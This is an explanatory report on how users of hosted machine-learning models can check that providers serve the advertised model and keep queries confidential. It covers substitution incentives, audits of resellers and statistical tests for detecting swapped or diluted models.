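# Assuring users of hosted machine-learning models: integrity of predictions and confidentiality of queries

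## Hosted models and the two properties a user wants shown

A hosted model is a machine-learning model that runs on a provider's servers and that users query over a network. This arrangement is also called machine learning as a service. The user needs no special hardware or copy of the model. A program sends a query (such as a question, a photograph, or a patient's record) to the endpoint, the address at which the provider serves the model, and receives a prediction.

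A model's output depends on its architecture, which is the plan of its calculations, and its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A large model has billions of weights, but the user of a hosted model sees only the answer and whatever the provider attaches to it. OpenAI's developer documentation, for instance, says a response can include a time stamp, a "model" field that names the model used, and log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to pieces of its text. The provider's software fills in the name, so a provider could run a different model and leave the field unchanged.

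So the user cannot see which computation produced the answer, and cannot see who read the question.

### The parties

*SoK: Machine Learning Governance* (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021) surveys ways to hold the makers and operators of models to account. It lists the parties to a machine-learning system as the end user, the model owner who has a task to solve, the builder who trains the model, the collector of the training data, adversaries, and a regulator or arbitrator. One organisation can fill several of these roles. Once the model is in service, the list shortens to the owner, the user and the provider who runs the model. The owner is often also the provider, but some companies publish their weights, and others then host the same model and sell access to it.

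When a hospital sends scans and case notes to a diagnostic model on a provider's servers, the hospital is the user. The patient sends no query and has no contract with the provider, but the query contains the patient's records and the answer informs the patient's treatment.

Between user and provider there may also be a gateway, a service that passes each query to one of several providers. OpenRouter, a large gateway for language models, chooses a provider at random, favoring those with better price, speed and reliability. If a request fails, it tries another. Two unconnected queries from one hospital can therefore go to two different companies. By default, OpenRouter does not filter providers by the precision at which they store the weights, and it allows providers that keep users' data and may train on it. Users can change both settings or name the provider they want. OpenRouter labels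 providers by data policy, but warns that the labels reflect its best knowledge and are not definitive. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes the result as a broken link between the model a client requests and the one that serves the call.

### Integrity and confidentiality

Chandrasekaran and colleagues name two properties that a provider may aim to show its users. Integrity means that the provider performed the computation correctly and used the advertised model, rather than, for example, a simpler and cheaper one. Confidentiality means that the user's query stays private. In their example, a hospital diagnoses patients by querying an online model, and the queries contain the patients' health conditions. The answer needs the same protection as the query, since a diagnosis reveals at least as much about the patient.

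The survey also names remedies for each property. For integrity, it points to verified computation, a field of computer science whose techniques let someone who has handed a calculation to another party check the result. Off-the-shelf techniques carry a large overhead for neural networks, and the survey cites SafetyNets, a 2017 system, as a more efficient adaptation. For confidentiality, it gives two cryptographic methods. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it cannot read, and secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. The survey assumes that the underlying computer systems are secure, and states that its solutions largely rely on this.

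Either property can hold while the other fails, as the hospital's case shows.

| | Confidentiality holds | Confidentiality fails |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity holds | The advertised model computes the diagnosis correctly, and nobody outside the hospital learns what the scan or the diagnosis contained. | The advertised model computes the diagnosis correctly, and an employee of the provider reads the patient's record in a log. |
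| Integrity fails | The hospital encrypts the record so that the provider cannot read it. The provider runs a smaller model on the encrypted record. | A smaller model makes the diagnosis, and the provider keeps the record to train on. |

A method that secures one property may not secure the other. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system in which a provider proves which model produced a response. The proof conceals the weights, the provider's hidden instructions to the model, and the intermediate steps, all of which are the provider's secrets. The provider still holds all the user data, so a hospital that received a valid proof would still have shown its patient's record to the provider. Encryption can let a server compute on data it cannot read, but the server may still compute the wrong thing, and encryption alone does not reveal that.

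### Trust and assurance

A provider can promise both properties in a contract, and many users will believe the promise. Chandrasekaran and colleagues draw on the computer-security researcher Matt Bishop to distinguish this kind of trust from assurance. As they read him, trust is the often ill-defined belief that a system is secure, while assurance is a set of techniques for using evidence to build confidence that the system meets its security requirements.

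The slides for Bishop's own course, UC Davis' *Lecture 14, April 29* (2026), treat trust more favorably, defining it as a measure of trustworthiness that relies on evidence. They define assurance as the confidence that comes from applying assurance techniques. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly defines assurance as whatever gives people good reason to be confident that a security or privacy claim holds or will hold. The definitions of trust differ, but assurance requires evidence in each case, and users of hosted models lack it. The "model" field in a response provides little evidence, as does a signed receipt, which Song dismisses as a statement by the party whose cheating the user wants to detect.

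The UC Davis slides also divide assurance by whether the evidence is about the policy, the design, the implementation, or the system's day-to-day operation. Operation is the hard one to assure here, because a provider could publish an excellent design and pass an inspection in March, and the hospital would still not know which model read a scan in June.

### What counts as the advertised model

Integrity requires a definition of "the advertised model", which is not obvious because a provider can run the same weights in many ways.

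Much of the difficulty comes from quantisation, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. According to OpenRouter's documentation, most language models today use 16-bit numbers, which take half the memory of 32-bit ones, and some providers go down to 8 or 4 bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits and 35 at 4 bits, so the 4-bit version can run on fewer or cheaper machines. Quantisation slightly changes the outputs, and for some prompts the answers may get worse.

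*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines model substitution as covertly using a different model from the one the provider advertises and bills for, and counts a heavily quantised version as a possible substitute. Quantisation that the provider discloses is not substitution under this definition. Some providers on OpenRouter openly list 8-bit endpoints, and a user who picks one gets what was advertised. Honest providers also serve the same model in different ways, which *API-TAIL* (2026) treats as the central obstacle for its substitution test.

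Researchers differ on which changes to a hosted model to count. Zhang and colleagues leave changes in reasoning effort and output randomness out of their audit because, they argue, a gateway that bills by the amount of text earns nothing extra from them. Song's definition includes the number format, the hidden instructions, the rule for choosing each next word and the reasoning budget. The wider definition seems right for a hospital. If doctors evaluated a diagnostic model before relying on it, their results hold for the configuration they tested, whether or not a gateway would profit from changing it.

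A provider can pin down such a definition with a commitment, a short published value that fixes a set of weights without revealing them. In the simplest construction, the provider combines the weights with a secret random number, runs the result through a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. Nobody can work out the weights from the fingerprint, and the provider cannot later pass off other weights as the ones it committed to. In Song's system, the published value covers the whole configuration, including the weights. A provider can commit to a poor model as easily as to a good one, so somebody still has to check that the published value matches the model that the doctors tested.

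Integrity is also a property of each individual prediction. Zhang and colleagues write the behaviour of an endpoint as a mixture, (1 − ε)P + εR, where P is the distribution of answers from the advertised model, R is the distribution from a cheaper model, and ε is the share of queries sent to the cheaper model. The service is honest when ε is 0, and every answer comes from the cheaper model when ε is 1. They call the cases in between dilution, and the user of a diluted service may still get the advertised model nine times in ten. *API-TAIL* describes such partial substitution as invisible in any single response. This matters to the hospital because each response concerns a patient.

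### Integrity and accuracy

Here, a prediction has integrity if the provider produced it by running the advertised model correctly, even if the prediction is wrong. A correctly run model that misses a tumour still meets this definition. Integrity fails if the provider substitutes a cheaper model, even one that finds the tumour. Chandrasekaran and colleagues call verifying the computation "fundamentally different" from methods that establish how much confidence a prediction deserves. Earlier in their survey, they use "integrity" more broadly, for the correctness of a system's outputs, which poor training data or a doctored input can spoil.

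Users can't easily tell from the outside why a hosted model's answers have got worse. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of degraded responses. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the problem to three infrastructure bugs and stated that the company never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. InfoQ (2025) placed the bugs in the infrastructure, the routing logic and the compilation of the software. By Anthropic's account, nobody meant to cheat, but some answers still failed the "performed correctly" half of integrity.

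Users complained again in spring 2026, but the cause was different. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes had affected its programming tool, Claude Code, and two related products, while the layer that runs the model was unaffected. A proof that the right model had run correctly would have detected the 2025 problem, at least where the bugs altered the computation itself. It would not have detected the 2026 problem if it covered only the model. Users' complaints alone were also weak evidence, since in 2025 Anthropic at first found them hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback.

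### Encryption in transit, at rest and in use

Almost every provider can truthfully tell a hospital that it encrypts data, but the protection depends on when the data is encrypted. Encryption in transit protects the query as it crosses the network, until the receiving server decrypts it. If the query passes through an ordinary gateway, the gateway decrypts it first and can read it before passing it on. Encryption at rest protects stored copies, so a thief who takes a disk cannot read them, but the provider normally has the key.

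Both measures protect the data from outsiders but not from the provider, whose server must hold the patient's record in memory in readable form to run the model in the usual way. Protection in use closes this gap. The two cryptographic methods in the 2021 survey never give the server a readable record, while confidential computing uses hardware to shield the running program and its memory from the machine's owner. *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022) reviews work that uses such hardware for confidentiality and integrity, and analyses the limits of existing systems.

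### Curious, malicious and rational providers

How much evidence a user needs depends on what the provider might do. Security researchers usually settle this by assuming a type of opponent.

An honest-but-curious provider follows the agreed protocol but reads whatever data it can. Because it runs the right model, it threatens the confidentiality of the hospital's queries but not the integrity of the predictions. A malicious provider may deviate from the protocol in any way. Song assumes a malicious provider that picks harmful configurations, colludes with customers, and abandons and retries proofs in the hope that a false one will pass. Evidence that holds against a malicious provider also holds against the other kinds, but it tends to require the most resources.

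The rational provider cheats only if it pays. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *VeriML*, a system for checking that a server did the machine-learning work a client paid for, assume a server that is "malicious but rational": it departs from the protocol only for economic gain, for instance by cutting training short. (In their setting the honest-but-curious party is the client, who may try to learn the model before paying for it.)

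*Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) models a rational provider's choice between honesty and cheating when providers post a deposit that they can lose. An honest provider earns a fee r for a query. One that runs a cheaper model also saves Δ, but with probability c an audit catches it and it loses a share α of its deposit S. Cheating then earns r + Δ − cαS on average, so honesty is at least as profitable when cαS ≥ Δ. If cheating saves one cent a query and a caught provider loses 500 dollars, auditing one query in 50,000 is enough to cancel the gain. The calculation assumes an honest auditor and an audit that never errs.

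Most hosted models involve no deposit, and the penalty is a lost customer or a lawsuit, which is harder to quantify. The formula still helps to explain why confidentiality is hard to enforce through penalties. An auditor can look for the trace, however faint, that a substituted model leaves in its answers, but an employee can read a patient's record without changing the answer at all. The chance of detection, c, is then close to zero, so even a very large penalty deters little.

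## Why a provider might serve a cheaper model than it advertises

### What a provider saves

A provider must keep a model's weights in its processors' memory to answer queries, so a larger model needs more processors. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, comes in versions with 405 billion and 70 billion weights. The larger version takes up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 203 gigabytes at 4 bits.

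The table converts these sizes into costs on processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, assuming that a processor rents for $2 an hour and each set-up answers 10,000 queries an hour.

| Model served | Memory for weights | Processors | Rent per hour | Cost per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion weights, 16 bits | 810 GB | 11 | $22 | 0.22 cents |
| 405 billion weights, 4 bits | 203 GB | 3 | $6 | 0.06 cents |
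| 70 billion weights, 16 bits | 140 GB | 2 | $4 | 0.04 cents |

The rent and the query rate are round numbers for illustration, but the ratios between the rows stay the same at any rent. A real service needs more processors than each row lists, because queries in progress also take up memory.

A company that resells access to another company's model pays by the token (a word or piece of a word) instead of renting processors, so serving a cheaper model saves it the difference between the two models' prices. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) puts the price of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at roughly a third of V4 Pro's for output and under a quarter for input. A reseller that charged for V4 Pro but secretly used Flash would save at least about two thirds of what it should have paid for each query.

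Researchers recognized the incentive to substitute models before chatbots became popular. *Methods for Accountability in Machine Learning Inference Services* (Canim, Kundu and Payne, 2019) describes a supplier that promises a neural network with hundreds of layers but runs a much simpler classifier, and an intermediary that claims to use Google's language model but uses one it built itself.

### When cheating pays

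A rational provider's calculation is much the same without a deposit, except that the chance of detection now depends on how much it diverts. If it sends a fraction f of its N monthly queries to a cheaper model, it saves s on each, and with probability p(f) somebody catches it and it loses L in future business. Substitution pays when

f · N · s > p(f) · L.

A provider that diverts half as many queries to a cheaper model saves half as much, so partial substitution is attractive only if the risk of detection falls faster than the saving. How fast the risk falls depends on the substitute. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) mixed answers from GPT-6 Astra with answers from the cheaper GPT-6 Luna and ran a statistical test on the mixtures. The test flagged all the simulated services that used only Luna, 77.7% of those that used it for half the answers, 4.0% of those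 that used it for a quarter, and none that used it for a tenth.

Suppose a provider handles a million queries a month and saves 0.18 cents on each one it diverts, as in the first and last rows of the table, and one customer runs such a test every month. Diverting every query saves 1,800 dollars but is certain to be detected, so it is profitable only if L is below 1,800 dollars. Diverting a quarter of them saves 450 dollars but is profitable for any L below 11,250 dollars.

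The calculation reverses when the substitute is easier to detect. When Claude Haiku 4.5 stood in for Claude Opus 5, the test flagged 94.1% of simulated services even though only a tenth of the answers were replaced. The same provider would save 180 dollars a month, so it would profit only if L were below about 191 dollars. These detection rates are probably too high, because Wu and colleagues chose their questions using the same substitute answers they later mixed in.

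A provider can also lower its risk of being caught by recognising likely test questions and sending only those to the advertised model, which keeps all its savings on ordinary traffic. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, note that the share of substituted answers in an audit may then differ from the share that ordinary users receive. Their audit of 250 short requests costs an estimated 0.3 to 4.8 cents, so the price of testing does little to protect a dishonest provider.

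### Why users rarely notice

A language model's answers vary from one run to the next, and even a good model fails often. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) gives an example from a public set of agent benchmarks in which Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on 61% of tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 50%, while Opus cost 3.36 times as much. Over 20 tasks, those rates mean about 12 successes against 10, a difference that luck could easily produce or hide.

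Some substitutes also do nearly as well as the original on the tasks a user happens to check. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o-mini with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that one reseller's answers resembled. The two scored 44.61% and 42.93% on graduate-level science questions, but 14.44% and 3.33% on competition mathematics, so only a user with hard problems would have had much chance of noticing the difference.

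Providers usually charge a fixed price per token, which makes this problem worse. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (2024) points out that a provider paid this way can raise its profit by generating the text with a cheaper model. Economists call this moral hazard, since the customer pays without seeing how much the provider chose to spend on quality. The standard remedy is to pay for results, and *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) suggests that a large healthcare company might have the market power to negotiate such terms.

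Simple versions of the remedy can still give the provider a reason to serve the cheaper model. Suppose a customer pays for each success and leaves after the first one. The provider collects one payment whichever model it uses, but with the figures above, reaching that success costs it about 2.75 times as much with Opus as with Sonnet, so it prefers Sonnet. Paying only if every task succeeds doesn't help if the customer leaves at the first failure, since the provider then earns nothing with either model. Velasevic and colleagues instead tie the payment to a running statistical test of which model the results resemble, so that serving the better model remains worthwhile for the provider no matter when the customer leaves. The customer needs a bigger budget when the two models are hard to tell apart. The customer also has to score the answers, which can take time. A hospital, for example, may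 not learn for months whether a diagnosis was right.

### Forms of substitution

A provider can swap in a smaller model from the same family, a quantised copy, an older version, a fine-tuned version, or a model from another family. Quantised copies are especially hard to detect. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, classifiers trained to identify models from their text did no better than guessing at telling 8-bit copies from the originals.

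However, low precision does not prove that a provider has substituted a cheaper model. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking model uses 4-bit weights by design, according to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking* page.

Routing is harder to classify because providers may do it openly or silently. When a filter flags a sensitive request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic passes the request to the less capable Opus 4.8 and notifies the user, according to a Taiwanese news report, 蕃新聞's *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026). DeepSeek announced that from 14 September 2026 it would send every request for V4 Pro to V4.1 Flash and charge the lower Flash price. Both providers disclose the change, so neither case is substitution. But a hospital that had tested V4 Pro and missed the announcement would have started using Flash without changing its code.

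### Load, settings and faulty software

A provider may also swap models without telling users for reasons other than profit. If the machines for one version of a model are overloaded, the provider may send requests to a less busy version. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* calls this potentially benign in intent but still a breach of the implicit contract with the user. A provider may also update a model's weights without changing its name.

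Anthropic's 2025 postmortem is the best account of an accidental change, and it includes figures for one of the three bugs it describes. From 5 August, Anthropic's software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server would probably have the next one sent there too, and some users were affected much more than others.

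Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen bad answers, so protecting confidentiality made a failure of integrity harder to find. Anthropic needed weeks to diagnose the fault even with full access to its servers, so an outside customer was very unlikely to be able to do so.

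Companies that host other people's open models can go wrong in more ways. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot AI traced a significant portion of users' odd benchmark results to wrong settings, such as the one that controls the output's randomness. After further tests, it called differences between other hosts' services and its own "widespread".

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* shows how large the differences between hosts can be. It sends each host 4,000 requests and checks the tool calls, which are the structured instructions a model uses to operate other software. On 15 November 2025, Moonshot's own service for Kimi K2 0905 and five outside hosts formatted every tool call correctly. Four others, including Together and Baseten, formatted about 72 to 73% correctly. vLLM and SGLang, two free programs for serving models, scored 76% and 73% in the same test, so ordinary software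 is enough to explain such results, even if the host isn't using a cheaper model.

In vLLM's report *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer ran the published Kimi K2 weights on vLLM and got 218 valid tool calls, where Moonshot's service had produced 1,286. One bug left out the marker for the start of the model's answer, so the model continued the conversation as plain text. Fixes to the formatting raised the count to about 1,000. Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the user had not offered, which Moonshot's service blocks with extra software, so part of the official service's advantage did not come from the weights.

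One host, Nebius, stands out in Moonshot's results. It made 644 tool calls, while the official service made 1,274. It scored 50.6% for calling tools at the right moments, far below the 80% that Moonshot considers acceptable. The test cannot distinguish a different model from a bad configuration. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it competes with the companies it grades.

### What audits of resellers have found

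The strongest evidence of substitution concerns resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues studied "shadow APIs", services that claim to sell access to well-known models, get around the makers' regional restrictions, and do not document where they send queries. (An API is the interface through which programs send queries.) The researchers found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services.

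Between September and December 2025, researchers tested 24 endpoints, eight models on each of three popular services. They used fingerprinting, which compares an endpoint's answers to a fixed set of questions with those of known models. Eleven endpoints failed, and three more matched the advertised model unusually poorly. Two of the services sold "GPT-5" whose answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and one of these charged the official GPT-5 price. In a trial on endpoints whose models the researchers knew, the method wrongly failed 3% of those serving the advertised model. That rate would produce about one false alarm among 24 endpoints, so chance errors are unlikely to account for all eleven failures.

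The individual fingerprint matches are less convincing. One service's GPT-4o-mini matched the larger GPT-4o, and another's GPT-5-mini matched the full GPT-5, but a reseller saves nothing by serving a more expensive model. The two "GPT-5" endpoints that matched GLM-4-9B also scored within 8 percentage points of the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics, which such a small model should not be able to do. Something was probably wrong at these endpoints, but the fingerprinting may have misidentified the substitute.

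Gemini 2.5 Flash had the correct fingerprint on all three services, yet it scored about 37% on medical exam questions, compared with 83.82% through the official service. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues conjecture that the resellers used the real model but cut back its reasoning to save money. They do not claim to have established what any operator intended.

A newer audit, by Wu and colleagues, covered 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They asked each service 25 questions, five times each, and compared the share of correct answers with the official service's. Their test flagged seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price, and two of the ten that charged the same or more. At one of the cheaper resellers, "Claude Opus 5" got 40.9% right, against 100% on the official service, and the gap was almost as wide on a retest 11 to 18 days later. But seven of the 35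 combinations of reseller and model that they retested gained or lost a flag. The researchers do not identify which models produced the answers or accuse anyone of deceit, since hidden instructions or changed settings could also lower the scores.

The two audits differ on whether a low price is a warning sign. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that price did not predict the loss of accuracy. They say this refutes the idea that more expensive resellers are more faithful, but 24 endpoints are too few to support that conclusion. The later audit flagged seven resellers in the cheaper group and two in the more expensive group, which suggests that cheap resellers are riskier, although a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Paying the official price is no guarantee, since both of the flagged resellers in the more expensive group charged it.

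Resellers can also raise their income without changing the model, by billing for more input tokens. For identical requests, five of the 20 resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did. Wu and colleagues could check account balances at six resellers, and one of the six had billed for the extra tokens. That reseller may have added a long hidden prompt to each request or overstated the count.

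Accusations against ordinary hosts have less evidence behind them. In *Kimi vendor verifier*, an April 2026 discussion on Hacker News, the operator of the Glama gateway wrote that it had removed all third-party providers because some were "obviously lying about their quantization". The comment named no provider and gave no measurements. The audits of resellers are much better evidence that customers did not get what they paid for, but neither proves that a particular operator swapped a model on purpose.

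## Testing which model is answering

A user who suspects that the provider has substituted a different model can send queries to the endpoint and compare the answers with what the advertised model would have produced. What the user can learn from this comparison depends mainly on whether they have only the text of the answers, the log probabilities as well, or the model's weights.

### False alarms and power

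Language models choose words partly at random, so *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the endpoint's answers come from the same distribution as the advertised model's. The test flags the endpoint if the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would plausibly explain.

The false-alarm rate, α, is the probability that a test flags an honest endpoint. A hospital that tested 20 honest endpoints at α = 0.05 would flag one on average. The test's power is the probability that it flags an endpoint whose answers come from a different distribution. A tester can gain power by accepting more false alarms, so a power figure means little without its α. Power also depends on the number of queries, how much the substitute differs from the advertised model, and the share of answers that come from the substitute.

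The tester also needs examples of P. The tester can generate them from the published weights if the model is open, or get them from the maker's own service if it is closed. Gao and colleagues point out that earlier answers from the same endpoint can also be used. A hospital could save the answers it received while its doctors were evaluating a diagnostic model and compare them with answers from later months. This would reveal a change, though not whether the provider was serving the advertised model to begin with.

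Asking a second provider is a poor substitute for a reference. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) notes that this doubles the cost, that two honest providers can return different answers, and that one company may control both providers.

### Tests that use only text

A single answer is weak evidence of which model wrote it. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on 90,000 prompts to distinguish LLaMA-2-13B's text from that of six smaller models. It rejected 36.1% of LLaMA-2-13B's answers and accepted 58.9% of the smaller models' answers. The classifiers in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* were about 50% accurate at distinguishing a model's text from that of its quantised copies.

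Gao and colleagues get further by pooling many answers. Their test estimates the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions, and works as follows:

1. Choose a set of prompts. Their main experiments used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, with an instruction to continue the paragraph.
2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from the reference model, and the same number from the endpoint.
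3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token. Average this count over pairs of reference answers (A), pairs of endpoint answers (B), and mixed pairs (C).
4. Compute A + B − 2C. If both sets come from the same model, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero.
5. Find out how often chance alone produces a result that large. The tester draws both sets from the reference model, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this many times. The share of repeats that reach the observed value is the p-value, and the test flags the endpoint if it is below α.

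Suppose two reference answers agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, two endpoint answers at 14, and a mixed pair at 10. The statistic is then 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. If only 8 of 1,000 repeats reach 6, the p-value is 0.008 and a test at α = 0.05 flags the endpoint. A tester who can't collect so many reference answers can instead shuffle the collected answers between the two sets, which may reduce the test's power somewhat.

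The test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked copies, at α = 0.05 and with an average of ten answers per prompt. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, but few users would mind that substitution.

The test detects a different model more easily than a quantised copy. Even in a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, it detected every swap between 13 models with 100% power, except for some pairs within the Llama family. It distinguished Llama 3.1 8B from the much larger Llama 3.1 70B with 75% power. Outputs were more alike within a model family than between models of similar size, which is unfortunate for users because a smaller model from the same family is an obvious substitute.

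### An audit of commercial endpoints

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served four of Meta's Llama models. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights, so an endpoint failed a test only if its outputs differed from those of both versions. They ran each test ten times and counted an endpoint as failing only if it failed at least half of the runs. Eleven endpoints failed, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

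Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. The distance between its Llama 3 8B and Meta's weights was about as large as the distance between Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Perplexity may still have been running the right model at a lower temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is), which would explain why its sample answers were less varied than the reference's. The auditors had requested a temperature of 1, but they could not tell from the text whether an endpoint had used it.

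All of Together's endpoints passed, although it was one of only two providers that disclosed changes likely to alter the output. Together disclosed that it used quantisation. Liang co-founded Together, but the researchers state that they shared nothing with any provider before publication.

The audit is therefore good evidence that a third of these endpoints did not behave like Meta's published models, but it does little to explain why. It is also only a rough guide to whether the answers had got worse, since the measured distance explained about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between endpoints on a set of programming problems.

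### Endpoints that substitute only some answers

The test quickly loses power if a provider diverts only some of its traffic. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, its power fell to chance when the provider substituted 20% of the answers. Power falls this quickly because the test statistic is a squared distance. If a share ε of the answers comes from another model, the endpoint's average answer moves a fraction ε of the way towards the substitute's, and the statistic shrinks to ε² of its full size. At 20% substitution, the signal is 4% of its full size, while the random variation between answers stays about the same.

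A test for dilution works better if it looks for individual answers that the advertised model would hardly ever give. Zhang and colleagues' IRIS does this by prompting an endpoint for random numbers or strings. Language models are bad at producing random output, and each has its own biases. A classifier learns these biases from labelled examples and scores how untypical each new answer is of the advertised model. An answer that scores above a chosen threshold counts as a "tell".

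Let q be the probability that an answer from the substitute is a tell. Each query to a diluted endpoint then produces a tell from the substitute with probability εq, and the chance of seeing none in m queries is (1 − εq)^m, which is at most e^(−εqm). To keep this chance below δ, the tester needs

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq).

If a provider diverts one query in ten (ε = 0.1), the probe has q = 0.42, and the tester accepts a 5% chance of missing the substitution (δ = 0.05), the formula gives 2.996 / 0.042, or about 72 queries. Halving the diverted share only doubles that number.

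The formula applies only if honest answers are rarely tells. If an honest answer is a tell with probability α₁, then m queries to an honest endpoint raise a false alarm with probability up to mα₁. To keep false alarms below 5% over 72 queries, α₁ must be below about 0.0007, or one honest answer in 1,440. By the same calculation that Zhang and colleagues use, the tester would need about 4,300 honest reference answers without a single tell to establish a rate that low.

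For a probe with q = 0.06 and an honest tell rate of 0.05, the formula gives 500 queries. But an honest endpoint would produce about 25 tells in 500 answers. The diluted endpoint's tell rate is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.051, so it would produce about 25.5. That difference of half a tell is too small to detect when the count varies by about five from one audit to the next. To tell the two rates apart with a 5% chance of error either way, the tester would need roughly half a million queries. Even the good probe would need about 500 if 5% of honest answers were tells.

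When tells are that common, the number of queries needed also grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so halving the diverted share quadruples it. A practical audit should therefore measure both rates before querying the suspect endpoint, as IRIS does.

Zhang and colleagues tried their test on mixtures of answers from 17 models on OpenRouter, using 80 queries per audit. It detected 30% dilution with an average power of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 0.017, and estimated the diverted share to within about 0.04. At 10% dilution, its power was only 0.30. These figures exclude 54 of the 272 pairs of models, where the substitute produced too few tells. Many of these were pairs of closely related models, such as two sizes of Qwen3.

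The test may also be too sensitive. When the researchers compared providers that served the same open model, IRIS distinguished 14 of 15 pairs. They attributed the differences to quantisation and low-level software. A hospital that relied on such a test would risk accusing providers who had done nothing wrong.

### Log probabilities

Some endpoints return the log probability of each token, which carries far more information than the text. Two models may both write "benign", but one gave the word a probability of 0.93 and the other 0.71. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* concludes that checks on log probabilities, where available, offer stronger guarantees than tests on text. LOGIC, a system from the company Inference.net, collects the 20 highest log probabilities at a sample of positions in an answer and compares them with those from a rerun of the model.

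But the provider's own software reports these numbers, so a dishonest provider can write an answer with a cheaper model, run the advertised model over the finished text, and return the log probabilities from that run. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to LOGIC and similar methods, arguing that the methods show only that the advertised model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. The substitution can still save the provider money because a model reads a finished text much more efficiently than it writes one, processing all the tokens at once instead of one by one. Karvonen and colleagues put the gain in throughput at three to five times.

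### Scoring answers with the weights

A tester who has the advertised model's weights can compute the log probabilities without relying on the provider. For each prompt, the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* ranks one answer from the endpoint among about 100 answers from the tester's own copy, by how likely their tokens are under the advertised model. If the endpoint runs that model, the ranks over many prompts should spread evenly from lowest to highest.

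Honest providers complicate this test because they choose their own temperatures, add hidden instructions, and penalise repeated words. *API-TAIL* builds on the observation that these settings shift all of an endpoint's answers together, whereas partial substitution adds a few answers that stand out from the rest.

The method runs the advertised model over each answer to measure the answer's surprisal, which is its negative log probability. It subtracts the surprisal expected of text generated by that model, then divides by the standard deviation. The resulting score, z, should be near 0 for a typical answer from the advertised model. The method then finds the temperature that brings the sum of the batch's scores closest to zero, which mostly corrects for an honest provider's unusual settings. Finally, it counts the answers whose z is still above 3.

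To decide how many answers can stand out before an endpoint is flagged, the tester runs the model locally under 16 to 19 plausible honest configurations. For each configuration, the tester finds the count that is exceeded in only 5% of simulated audits, then uses the highest of these counts as the threshold. In one setting, the test flagged an endpoint if more than 7 of 200 answers stood out.

The researchers evaluated this on 143,955 responses. They audited 26 endpoints they classed as honest (17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and 9 serving Gemma-4-31B-it), and none had a false-alarm rate above 0.069. With 200 requests and 10% of the answers substituted, power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings, with a median of 0.99. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one processor.

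The classification relied on what the providers advertised and documented, plus a short check that they obeyed the temperature setting. If any of the 26 providers substituted a different model without saying so, the audit did not detect it.

Detection was weakest when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. Audits with short answers detected Qwen3.6-27B standing in for Qwen3.8-27B only 33% to 42% of the time. With long answers from the developer's own platform, power never rose above 0.07, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. Endpoints quantised to 4-bit weights also nearly always passed on short answers, partly by design, because the set of honest configurations includes some low-precision versions.

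The studies set themselves different tasks, so their headline figures cannot be compared directly:

| Test | What replaced the advertised model | Share of answers replaced | Queries | What counted as honest | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | A quantised or watermarked copy | All | About 250 | One reference | 0.77 (median) |
| Zhang and colleagues | A different model | 30% | 80 | One trusted endpoint | 0.85 (mean, without the hardest pairs) |
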